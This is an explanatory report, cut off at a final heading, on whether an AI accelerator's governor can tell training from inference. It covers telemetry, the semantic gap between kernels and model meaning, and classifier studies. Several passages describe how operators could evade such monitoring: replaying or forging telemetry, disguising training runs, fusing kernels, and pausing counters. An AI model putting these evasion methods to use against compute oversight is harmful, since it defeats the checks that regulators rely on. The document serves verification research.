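# Whether a single AI accelerator can tell what workload it is running

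## The chip, its workloads and the proposed on-chip governor

An AI accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Developers typically train the largest models on more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs at once, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Many proposals for governing AI start from the hardware because chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make, while anyone can copy data or an algorithm.

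The usual rule is a threshold on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would go further by monitoring training above certain thresholds and restricting or prohibiting it, while leaving inference (running finished models) alone.

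Existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. A treaty between rivals would need something better. Under one family of proposals, a component on or attached to each accelerator, called the on-chip governor, would observe the chip's work and judge whether it complies. The governor's local view is everything it can observe without information from another machine or person.

Suppose a treaty limits large training runs and an inspector queries the governor on one chip. The verdict depends on whether the chip is training a model, how large that model is, and how many other chips are working on it. NVIDIA's A100 performs at most 312 trillion half-precision operations a second, a figure that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) cite in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. At that rate, one chip would need about ten thousand years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations,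 so a training run crosses it only through the combined work of many chips over many weeks.

### What the chip runs

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running or changing a model means doing arithmetic with those weights. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point format, so a combined multiply-add counts as two.

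Operations can be counted in more than one way. Kimpson and colleagues separate the operations that the silicon executes from those that the algorithm requires. The two counts differ when, for example, a developer recomputes intermediate results to save memory. The number format also matters. The same A100 peaks at 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers on its specialised ones.

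The chip receives its work as a series of kernels, each a small program, such as one matrix multiplication, that the chip runs as a unit. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in both training and inference. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that put it at over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. Dedicated circuits called tensor cores perform most of these multiplications.

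Pretraining is the first and usually the longest training of a model, and it starts from random weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It may change all the weights (full fine-tuning) or keep them fixed and train a small set of added ones, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Training therefore differs from inference in that weights change on the chip during the run, while pretraining and fine-tuning differ in whether the weights had already been trained before the run began.

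Training proceeds in steps, which a run repeats over and over. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide a step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of training data, layer by layer, and makes its predictions; the program then computes a single number, the loss *L*, for how wrong they are. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and works out a gradient for each weight *w*, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The optimizer update moves every weight against its gradient. In the simplest version,

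*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer sets. Inference consists of the forward pass alone.

A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so training takes about three times the computation of inference for the same number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Rahman and Tajdari base part of their case on this ratio. The optimizer update does little arithmetic on each weight but has to fetch and rewrite every weight being trained, so memory bandwidth probably limits its speed. The chip's power draw falls during the update, which Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the most distinctive feature of training.

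Updates can be rare because a developer may use gradient accumulation, which means running the forward and backward passes on several small batches and adding up the gradients before making one update. A short observation may then contain no update. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) follows Gargiulo and Kulp in counting a stretch of recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, so the paper's detection rates exclude five-second stretches that contain only part of a step.

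Language-model inference has two phases. In prefill, the model can process all the prompt's tokens together in large matrix multiplications. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the weights, so unless many users' requests share that pass, the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory rather than multiplying them.

### What the chip can measure now

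NVIDIA GPUs report on themselves through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a software interface. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of its readings, which every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides, and sample them once a second:

- processor utilization and memory utilization, in per cent;
- memory used, in megabytes;
- power draw, in watts, and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and of the memory;
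- traffic out of the chip and into it over PCIe, the bus that connects it to its host computer.

Collecting these does not measurably slow the workload, and none of them exposes code, weights or training data.

The utilization figures are easy to misread because they measure the share of time the chip is active, not the amount of work done. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines processor utilization as the percentage of the last sample period (between a sixth of a second and one second) during which at least one kernel was executing, and memory utilization as the percentage during which the chip was reading or writing its main memory. A small kernel that runs continuously on one part of the chip therefore produces a processor reading of 100%, as does a matrix multiplication that uses the whole chip.

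Data-center operators can get more detailed figures from the hardware's performance counters. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for its monitoring tool DCGM, lists the activity of the multiprocessors (the blocks of cores that make up a GPU), the tensor cores, the circuits for 64-, 32- and 16-bit numbers, and the memory. It also lists traffic over PCIe and over NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs. The nine NVML readings don't include NVLink traffic, which is directly relevant to whether a chip is working with others.

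These counters still give averages, which DCGM reads once a second by default and at most ten times a second. Tensor-core activity of 20% may mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors ran at full capacity for the whole interval, or that all of them did so for a fifth of it. NVIDIA describes the metrics as "interval averages, not a kernel trace", and they do not identify the kernel that caused a value. On some GPUs the hardware cannot read certain counters together, so DCGM samples them in turn and estimates the rest. Reading the counters requires administrator rights, and an administrator can pause them with one command, after which the fields return blanks.

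Developers who want to follow individual kernels use a profiler. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems records timestamps for all kernels and memory copies at low overhead, according to *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026), a study of data processing on GPUs. Its companion, Nsight Compute, gives much more detail. *Optimas* (2026), a framework for tuning GPU programs, uses it to collect more than 1,200 hardware counters. Nsight Compute runs each kernel many times to gather so many metrics, which slows the job. Rahman and Tajdari give an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for an earlier monitoring system that depended on it, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown from comprehensive profiling at two to ten times. The difference may reflect how many counters each setup collects, but even the lower figure rules out continuous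 use on a working chip.

Sampling causes far less slowdown. McDougall and colleagues cut the average to 0.045% by profiling only an occasional kernel, and only with counters that can be read without rerunning it. Their system fills the gaps by pooling samples from many GPUs that run the same popular programs, 100,000 in their simulation. A governor on one chip would have to collect its samples over time instead, which might well be possible during a training run that repeats the same kernels for weeks.

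### Where the observer sits

Readings can come from three places, which differ in what can be measured there and in who controls them. The first is inside the chip, where a governor would sit. Circuits there could count instructions, or track data crossing the chip's boundary, before any of the operator's software handles the result.

The monitoring position that exists today is software that reads the chip through NVML or DCGM. This software collects many kinds of readings at a low rate and normally runs under the operator's control. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could report values without measuring them, or replay readings from a permitted workload while a hidden one is running.

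A verifier can also place its own sensor outside the chip. Kimpson and colleagues mention a meter on the power feed and, beside the rack, an antenna, a microphone or a thermal camera. The operator controls none of the chips or software that these measurements pass through. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around the GPU's power cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current. They sampled it ten million times a second, so five seconds of recording gave 50 million values from this one quantity, compared with 45 from the nine NVML readings over the same time. A much lower rate would have been enough, since most of the useful signal lay below about 20 kHz and recognition was hardly worse when they kept one sample in 256. However, somebody has to install the coil on the operator's premises, and the authority would probably have to monitor it there continuously.

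### The governor as a proposal

The on-chip governor is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a class that O'Gara and colleagues surveyed after a workshop in August 2024. Such mechanisms might report how much computation a training run used, which chips it connected, or where a chip is. Some would prevent a chip from running without a licence.

Ansari finds three designs in the literature for metering computation on the chip itself. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Another, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), adds a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The cheapest adapts the H100's existing counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and NVLink traffic. Ansari judges this design the weakest against an adversary because engineers designed the counters for debugging. Ansari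 rates on-chip metering as a whole "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry the mechanism.

Current GPUs have no such governor. Monfared and colleagues write that even the H100 lacks sealed logging and hardware-level oversight, and that a host computer with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Kimpson and colleagues likewise say that the tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware these schemes need "do not yet exist". Researchers studying whether a chip's signals reveal its workload have therefore used ordinary telemetry software or external probes. A governor inside the chip might observe more than either, but no one has built one to test this.

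### Measured, inferred and told

A governor could base its verdict on what it measures, what it infers from those measurements, and what outside parties report to it. Much of the disagreement about governors is about which of these categories a given fact belongs to. For example, a governor might measure a brief dip in power draw every two seconds. To infer that each dip marks an optimizer update, it would need either a theory of how training behaves or a set of labelled examples. If 9 × 10²⁵ operations had already been used to train the weights on other machines, the governor would have to get that information from someone else, because nothing it can observe locally records it.

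The boundary between measurement and inference shifts with the place of observation. A trustworthy counter inside the chip would measure the number of operations directly. A power meter outside cannot, and Kimpson and colleagues show why with a simple model:

*P*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) · *F*(*t*) + *P*₀(*t*)

*P* is the power draw, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation uses, and *P*₀ is all other power draw, such as idle draw and cooling. The meter measures only *P*. The operator can influence *r* through the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the voltage, and can also vary *P*₀. A chip doing few operations per second at high energy per operation can therefore draw the same power as one doing many at low energy.

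Information from outside the chip may be false. The simplest form is a declaration, in which the operator states what work the chip is running. Kimpson assumes a verifier who does not trust the declaration and tests it against the electrical current the chip draws. Outside information can also carry a cryptographic signature, which shows who vouched for it and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may still have been wrong or dishonest.

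There are four views on what a governor could do. The most optimistic is that the chip's own signals are enough to establish at least whether it is training, which Rahman and Tajdari have tried to show with a classifier that uses the nine readings. A more modest view is that the governor should only check whether the signals match what the operator has declared, without trying to identify an arbitrary workload. Supporters of designs such as FlexHEG would give the chip signed facts from outside, because they hold that the size of a run and a model's history cannot be determined from what the chip observes locally. Sceptics argue that pretraining, fine-tuning and inference are not distinct at the level of a single chip, so better sensors would not help.

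## What is lost when a model becomes a stream of kernels

A treaty on AI training would refer to models, weights and training runs, but an accelerator receives kernels, memory addresses and numbers. The semantic gap is the difference between the operations a chip executes and what they mean for a model, such as "this is a weight update". Software translates the developer's program into a form the chip can run in several stages, and each stage widens the gap by dropping names or relations that a governor would need.

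### From source code to kernel launches

The source code of a language model written in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, has explicit names for almost everything a verifier would ask about. In it, the developer defines the layers, marks their weights as trainable, computes the loss and passes the weights to an optimizer. If the model serves users, other software records which user sent each prompt.

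The first thing lost is the identity of the user's prompt. Software on the host computer splits the text into tokens, replaces each token with an integer and often combines several users' requests into one batch. On the chip, each token becomes a row of numbers in a matrix. Only the serving software records which rows belong to which user. A row from a training document has the same form as a row from a prompt.

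The layers are lost next, when the model becomes a graph. According to *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning systems generally express a model this way. The graph's nodes are operators, such as matrix multiplication, and its edges are tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between operators. For training, the framework adds the operators of the backward pass. A layer is now a few nodes among many, but the graph still shows how the operators connect. One could follow the edges from a weight to the loss, then back through the gradients to the weight's update.

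Most systems then run each operator as a separate kernel, so one inference pass can require hundreds or thousands of launches. These launches do not include the graph, so an edge between two operators is represented only by a memory address that one kernel writes to and another reads from.

Many operators reach the chip through libraries of ready-made kernels. NVIDIA documents one matrix-multiplication function whose inputs include a flag for whether the operation is part of the gradient computation. The operation underneath has no such flag. It is the general matrix multiplication, or GEMM, which NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide* defines in effect as

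*C* ← *αAB* + *βC*

where *A*, *B* and *C* are matrices and *α* and *β* are single numbers. In a forward pass the weights go in as *A* and the layer's input as *B*, but the definition treats them as two matrices of numbers and nothing more.

The chip receives machine code, the addresses and dimensions of the matrices, and the number of threads to start. McDougall and colleagues found that even the driver, the software that passes work to the GPU, receives only the stream of kernels and cannot readily identify which application they belong to. Their 154 test programs launched between 14 and 128,838 kernels per batch. Each kernel has a name, but whoever writes the kernel chooses it.

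### Fused kernels and smaller numbers

The stream also depends on choices that leave the model unchanged. A kernel normally writes its results to the chip's main memory, and the next kernel reads them back. Compilers avoid some of this traffic by fusing several consecutive kernels into one. PyTorch and similar frameworks fuse small groups of neighbouring operators by rule. *Ada-MK* (2026) describes FlashAttention, a specialised kernel that uses a single launch for all the steps of attention, the operation through which tokens draw on one another.

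Fusion can go much further. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports an experiment on an Apple M4 Pro in which a single kernel replaced eleven operations in one block of a language model and gave bit-for-bit the same result. Someone counting launches would see one where there might have been eleven, and some intermediate results might never reach main memory.

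A megakernel puts the whole model into one launch. Cheng and colleagues built a compiler that does this automatically for inference, including the communication between GPUs, after the user changes a few lines of a PyTorch program. On five models and three generations of NVIDIA GPU, its megakernels ran as fast as existing systems or up to 1.7 times faster. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to remove kernel boundaries, and a governor could not treat missing boundaries as a sign of evasion. CUDA Graphs, an older technique, also reduces the overhead of launching kernels, but it replays a recorded sequence and keeps the boundaries, as *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) points out.

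A megakernel preserves the relations between operators. In Cheng and colleagues' design, some of the chip's multiprocessors act as schedulers and pass tasks to the rest according to a graph that the compiler prepared in advance. The relations are now in the kernel and its stored task graph instead of the order of launches, so a governor that only tracked launches would miss them. These megakernels run inference. A training step could presumably be compiled into a megakernel too, although its backward pass and optimizer would make the job larger.

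Lower precision changes the signals in a different way. Storing an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix in 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers cuts it from 134 MB to 67 MB, which halves the memory traffic from reading it. Because 8-bit formats cover a narrow range of values, software rescales the numbers, and a version of NVIDIA's multiplication function takes a scaling factor for each input matrix. These scaling factors may reveal the number format, but they don't reveal which matrix holds the weights, since each matrix has one.

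Format and dimensions together also determine which circuits perform a multiplication. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* describes a 16-bit layer with 33,708 outputs that could not use the tensor cores under older versions of NVIDIA's library, because 33,708 is not divisible by eight. Adding four dummy outputs fixed this. In another example, a batch of 4,095 tokens instead of 4,096 moved the weight-gradient multiplication to the general-purpose cores but did not affect the forward pass. Newer versions of the library have narrowed the difference in speed, but a governor that relied on tensor-core activity could have obtained different readings for the same model when the batch size changed by one token.

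### One linear layer, forward and backward

The linear layer is the main building block of a language model. Let *X* be its input, with one row for each of 4,096 tokens and 8,192 numbers in each row. Let *W* be its weights, an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. The forward pass computes

*Y* = *XW*

Each entry of *Y* is a sum of 8,192 products, so it takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. *Y* has 4,096 × 8,192 entries, which makes the total

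2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹¹ operations.

An A100 running at its 16-bit peak would finish in just under two milliseconds.

In training, the backward pass reaches this layer with a matrix *dY*, which holds the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of *Y*. From it the program must work out the same rates for the input, *dX*, because the preceding layer needs them, and for the weights, *dW*, because the optimizer needs them. The forward rule, written for one entry, is

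*Yᵢⱼ* = Σₖ *Xᵢₖ* *Wₖⱼ*

The entry *Xᵢₖ* therefore affects the loss through every entry in row *i* of *Y*, and the weight *Wₖⱼ* affects it through every entry in column *j*. Adding up those effects gives

*dX* = *dY* · *Wᵀ*

*dW* = *Xᵀ* · *dY*

where *ᵀ* means that rows and columns change places. Both are matrix multiplications.

| Multiplication | Left matrix | Right matrix | Result | Operations |
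|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y* = *XW* | 4,096 × 8,192 | 8,192 × 8,192 | 4,096 × 8,192 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| *dX* = *dY* · *Wᵀ* | 4,096 × 8,192 | 8,192 × 8,192 | 4,096 × 8,192 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| *dW* = *Xᵀ* · *dY* | 8,192 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 8,192 | 8,192 × 8,192 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |

The multiplication for *dX* has the same shapes as the forward pass because this layer has as many outputs as inputs. Unequal widths would not help a governor much, because a typical language model has pairs of layers in which one widens the data, say from 1,024 numbers per token to 4,096, and the next narrows it back. Computing *dX* for the widening layer involves the same shapes as running the narrowing layer forward. The transposed matrix does not reliably identify the backward pass either, because frameworks differ in how they lay out weights in memory and in which matrix they pass first.

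Inference can produce the same matrix shapes as the multiplication for *dW*, even though that multiplication looks more distinctive because it sums over the tokens and its result is as large as the weight matrix. This happens, for example, when 8,192 tokens pass through a layer with 4,096 inputs and 8,192 outputs.

No single multiplication, then, shows that a chip is training, because training differs from inference in where the results go. During inference, *Y* passes to the next layer, the program can soon discard *X*, and *W* stays the same. During training, the program has to keep *X* for the backward pass or recompute it then, because *dW* depends on it. The optimizer then uses *dW* to overwrite *W*, and the next step reads the new values. To recognise training, a governor would have to connect events some time apart: a multiplication read its weights from a region of memory, a gradient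 derived from that multiplication changed the same region, and later multiplications used the changed contents.

For this layer, the simplest update takes about 1.3 × 10⁸ operations, one multiplication and one subtraction per weight. The three matrix multiplications take 1.65 × 10¹² operations, about 12,000 times as many.

The update need not even be a separate kernel. Putting *A* = *Xᵀ*, *B* = *dY*, *C* = *W*, *α* = −*η* and *β* = 1 into the formula for a general matrix multiplication gives

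*W* ← *W* − *η* · *Xᵀ* · *dY*

which computes the gradient and applies the update in one operation. NVIDIA's guide to matrix multiplication mentions an everyday use of *β* = 1 in a forward pass, which is to add a skip connection (earlier values that bypass a layer and rejoin its output). The same kernel could serve for both, and only the role of *C* before and afterwards would distinguish them. Developers of large models usually prefer optimizers that keep running averages for every weight, which don't fit this formula, so in practice the update is normally easier to find than this.

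Watching for writes to long-lived memory is not enough to detect training. Loading a new model overwrites the old weights without any training. A language model generating text also keeps adding to its key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for earlier tokens, and later multiplications read from that cache. To identify a write as a weight update, a governor would have to trace the new values back to a gradient.

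### Where the term "semantic gap" comes from

Security researchers met this problem on ordinary computers in the early 2000s. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the software that runs it is called a hypervisor. Researchers proposed moving services such as logging and intrusion detection from the operating system into the hypervisor, where an intruder who had taken over the operating system could not switch them off. But the hypervisor handles memory pages, disk blocks and processor events, while security policies concern files, users and processes. The researchers called this difference a semantic gap and warned that translating between the two levels might be impossible if an intruder had modified the operating system.

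They also noted that some services don't need the higher-level concepts. A secure log, for example, can record enough to replay everything a machine did without interpreting any of it. The nearest equivalent on an accelerator would be a plain count of operations, which doesn't depend on what the operations are for.

In 2003 Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed detecting attacks by reading a virtual machine's memory and registers through the hypervisor, a technique that became known as virtual machine introspection. *RealmEye* (2026) traces the two decades of work that followed, and *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) still defines the problem as interpreting raw bytes in terms of the concepts that policies use.

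*SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, illustrates the problem with the simple task of listing the programs running on a virtual machine. The hypervisor has to find the memory that describes running programs, know how the operating system arranges each description, and turn the bytes back into names and numbers. Linux keeps these descriptions in a linked list, which a monitoring tool can follow from its start, but Linux schedules programs from a different structure. Malicious software can remove itself from the list, stay in the scheduler's structure, and keep running without appearing in the tool's results.

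Jain and colleagues use "weak semantic gap" for the engineering task of reconstructing meaning when the operating system behaves as expected, which they regard as largely solved. When the operating system is hostile, they call the problem the strong semantic gap, and they knew of no solution to it. Most tools learned what to look for from a clean copy of the system and assumed that the monitored copy would behave the same way.

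This distinction applies to accelerators almost unchanged. A classifier trained on laboratory runs that correctly labels similar ones has dealt with the weak gap. Under a treaty between rivals, the governor faces the strong gap, because the operator writes the software that the governor has to interpret.

The timing problem also applies here. A single snapshot of memory cannot reveal a violation that consists of a sequence of operations, and training is such a sequence. Scanning frequently helps but adds overhead. One system that Jain and colleagues cite took 50 milliseconds per scan and kept the overhead at 1% by scanning every five seconds, so it could miss short-lived changes between scans.

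Introspection research also produced an idea that might help a governor. Some systems build what the survey calls robust signatures. They alter fields in the operating system's data at random, note which changes make it crash, and base recognition on properties that an attacker cannot alter without causing a crash. By analogy, a signature for training should rest on properties the operator cannot remove while still training the model, such as the dependence of new weights on old weights and gradients. Kernel names, launch counts and number formats are poor candidates because the operator can easily change them.

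Linux has public source code and runs on millions of machines, while a developer's training software is private and changes often. But a model contains fewer kinds of object than an operating system. The survey cites a count of 231 types of data structure in the core of a running Linux system, whereas a simple account of training needs only weights, activations, gradients, optimizer state and a few others.

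### An experiment in labelling GPU memory

A governor that could locate the weights in memory could monitor them for updates. In 2025 a research group tested whether memory activity alone is enough to work out what a GPU is storing where, having already done this for inference on an ordinary processor. The group wanted to build an instrument that outside parties could use to monitor AI deployments under an international agreement.

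The group wanted to know how often, and in what way, the running program accessed each 4 KB page of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's standard profiling interface could not supply this because it reports how many times a multiprocessor loaded data but not from which addresses. The group instead used NVBit, a tool that inserts extra instructions into a kernel's machine code before it runs. These instructions recorded the kernel's memory accesses, including whether each was a read or a write, the type of data and the caching policy.

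A modern GPU can have hundreds of thousands of threads accessing memory millions of times a second, so storing every event was not feasible. Sending the events to the host computer would have overloaded its connection to the GPU. Even keeping exact running totals would have taken about 10 GB, with 60 eight-byte totals for every page of an 80 GB memory.

The group kept approximate totals on the GPU in a count-min sketch, a small table with several rows of counters. Each row has its own hash function, which picks one counter in that row for each event, and the program adds one to that counter. To estimate how often an event has occurred, the program looks up the event's counter in every row and takes the smallest value. Other events may share a counter and inflate it, so the estimate can be too high but never too low. The sketch compressed the totals by several orders of magnitude.

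The group generated about 1,000 example inference processes with varying model architectures, sizes, batch sizes, text lengths and methods of choosing the next token. It then trained a small neural network to label each page with the object stored there, such as feed-forward weights, the key-value cache or output scores. The network correctly labelled 95% of pages from runs not used in training. Random guessing would have scored about 7%, and always naming the most common object about 33%.

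This is good evidence that memory activity carries meaning across many model designs. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) uses a similar approach on ordinary computers, interpreting memory with machine learning instead of handwritten rules. For a governor, though, the GPU result has several limits.

The method depended on instrumented kernels, and the group didn't report how much the instrumentation slowed the work. Each result needed only two minutes of inference, but the group still listed lower overhead as future work and suggested instrumenting only every *n*th kernel or only certain slices of time. None of the examples came from training, so they contained no gradients or optimizer state. The network learned to recognise weights from programs that read them constantly and never update them. It might well fail on weights that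 change every few seconds, which are the ones a governor most needs to find.

The host computer did nothing to deceive the network, and the group left resistance to interference for later work. The experiment addressed what Jain and colleagues call the weak gap. An average over pages can also hide errors that matter. At the same error rate, a full 80 GB memory would contain about a million mislabelled pages, or 4 GB, more than enough to hold the small set of added weights that low-rank adaptation trains.

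### Where meaning could be recovered, and at what cost

Reading hardware counters is the least intrusive method, and it can separate some activities that use the same operation. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an A100 with its L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip, cut to an eighth of its capacity. Matrix multiplications from prefill lost up to 80% of their speed, while those from decode hardly slowed. When the cache was instead made slower to respond, decode slowed more than prefill. Counters for cache and memory traffic might therefore distinguish the two phases, although Ma and Forzani were studying how to slow a chip down and did not test this. The forward pass and the *dX* multiplication of the linear layer would be much harder to separate, because their shapes and arithmetic are identical.

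A governor would also have to read the counters sparingly. When McDougall and colleagues sampled one kernel in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the average slowdown rose to 7.55%. Counter totals reveal relatively little about a developer's work, but they can't be assumed harmless. Monfared and colleagues require that monitoring not leak a model's architecture, training data or application logic.

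Memory addresses can show how kernels are related, which counters cannot. With a record of what each kernel reads and writes, a governor could trace a gradient into the weights. Totals per page, like those in the memory-layout experiment, would not be enough because they omit the order of events. They might show that a page had many reads and some writes, but not that the reads continued after a write. Dedicated circuits could do better. Jain and colleagues describe prototypes that track writes on an ordinary computer's memory bus in units smaller than a page, though at the time these existed only in simulators and reprogrammable chips. Addresses also reveal more than counters do about how a developer arranges weights and caches, and perhaps about the size of the model, which a system called Wave tries to estimate from memory and operation patterns.

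The kernels' machine code is a richer source. An analyser could work out from the instructions that load, multiply and store data that a kernel computes *αAB* + *βC*, and read the addresses of *A*, *B* and *C* from the arguments of each launch. It could then match the outputs of one kernel to the inputs of another to rebuild part of the original graph, and look for a loop from the weights through the gradients and back to the weights. The paper on the memory-layout experiment suggests that this analysis might be more elegant and efficient than the neural network it used.

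Most of this analysis would be needed only once for each distinct kernel, so the runtime overhead could be low, but no one in this literature has demonstrated it for training. Several things would make it hard. A general-purpose library kernel has the same code in the forward and backward passes, so the analyser would have to use the arguments to tell them apart. Programs reuse memory, so one address may hold an activation and, a moment later, a gradient. In a megakernel, much of the structure is in the stored task graph rather than in the instructions. A hostile developer could also write kernels to confuse the analyser.

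Familiar code is much easier to recognise. McDougall and colleagues identify each kernel by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its machine code. They matched sequences of 10,000 kernels to known programs with about 95% accuracy, and sequences of 500 with about 80%. This matching requires a reference, so it is more useful for checking a declaration than for interpreting an unknown program.

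Code is also more sensitive than counter readings. Patagonix, a monitoring system for virtual machines, looked up the hashes of running programs in an outside database, and Jain and colleagues object that this told the database's owner what customers were running. McDougall and colleagues treat kernel sequences as private for the same reason. They propose that developers disguise kernel names with a secret value that differs for each application. This protects a developer from competitors, but a verifier could not recognise a familiar kernel unless the developer shared the secret.

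Finally, access to the whole program would restore nearly all the missing names. An inspector given the source code and the compiled graph could read off the layers, the loss and the optimizer without slowing the chip. But the operator would also be revealing its architecture and training methods, which are among the things it most wants to protect. And the source code describes only what a program would do if someone ran it. Jain and colleagues held that a solution to the strong semantic gap could not rely on conclusions drawn from source code without checking them against the running system. A governor would likewise need evidence that the kernels on the chip came from the program the inspector had read.

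## The case that a chip's own signals separate training from inference

A governor might recognise training from patterns in the chip's power draw and memory use, without interpreting kernels, addresses or source code. Training includes a backward pass and a weight update, whatever the model, framework or number format, and inference includes neither. Both steps take time, move data through memory and draw current, so they may produce such a pattern.

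The view is attractive because it relies on parts of training that an operator cannot leave out. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can move energy use around or do less training, but cannot reduce training's energy use to that of inference without dropping the weight update. They also regard their results as a lower bound, because they used nine slow readings, and a governor with faster or more detailed signals would still have those nine unless someone had forged them.

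### Earlier work on identifying jobs

Operators of shared computing clusters have long wanted to identify jobs from sensor readings to help them allocate hardware. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a cluster of NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Each job trained one of 26 neural-network architectures. The challenge was to name the architecture from about 60 seconds of data from seven GPU sensors covering utilization, memory, temperature and power.

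Tang and colleagues got their best results from a random forest, which both later studies also used. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the examples. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and the forest combines the trees' results. Tang and colleagues reduced each recording from 3,780 numbers to 28, which described how much each sensor's readings varied and which sensors varied together. The forest identified the right architecture for 93.02% of recordings from the middle of a job. Accuracy fell to 81.80% for recordings from the first minute, possibly because jobs start by loading data, which looks much the same for every model.

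The result showed that slow, coarse readings can carry a lot of information about a chip's work. But every labelled job was a training job, so the result did not show that these readings can separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari cite the study as evidence that AI work can be distinguished from other computing, but it had no labelled non-AI jobs for comparison.

### Nine readings, once a second

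Rahman and Tajdari collected a much broader set of examples, with 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters, and the inference runs included a model with 671 billion. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

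For their main result, they divided each run into overlapping 30-second windows. Each window holds about 30 samples of each reading, and from these they calculated 166 features. Most were simple statistics of one reading, such as its average, range or spread. Others described how memory use grew, how much of the time the chip was idle, and whether power followed a repeating pattern. They then fitted a random forest with 400 trees to label each window as training or not.

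The forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly, and 98.15% when the windows were five seconds long. Always answering "training" would have been right roughly 62% of the time, because about that share of the runs were training. The forest recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training, an error rate that would matter more across a large fleet of chips.

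How much the 98.2% means depends on which examples the researchers kept out of the fitting data. They kept each run whole, so no run contributed windows to both fitting and testing. But they had run many workloads several times, and a test run could have a near twin in the fitting data. The paper presents the figure as a baseline for ordinary work, yet it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones as well. Other tests kept out more:

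| Kept out of the fitting data | Accuracy on what was kept out |
|---|---|
| Individual runs | 98.2% |
| One undisguised workload at a time | 97.6% on average |
| One GPU model at a time | above 99% for each of the nine |
| One family of disguises at a time, without knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% on average, 59.1% at worst |
| The same, including disguises made with knowledge of the classifier | 92.2% on average, 42.6% at worst |

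The transfer to unseen GPU models is encouraging for a verifier, who could not collect examples on every new chip before it went into service. The transfer accuracy is probably higher than the 98.2% because it covers only undisguised work. Variety in the fitting data was essential. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted a classifier on one data-center GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%, but a classifier fitted on one consumer GPU often fell below 50% on data-center GPUs. The transfer test also varied the chip more than the work, since many of the same workloads ran on several GPU models.

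Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, reached only 89.8% on the same data. The eight-point gap suggests that the result depends on combinations of features, not on any single reading. For example, the same variation in power could mean different things depending on memory use.

Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether the reported power was accurate. On a desktop computer with one GPU, they compared it with readings from a smart plug at the wall. For 13 ordinary workloads the relation was

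wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 W

so an extra watt in the GPU's own reading corresponded to almost exactly one watt at the wall. The remaining 76 W was the rest of the computer. At least on this honest machine, the telemetry measured something physical.

### Detection rates for disguised training

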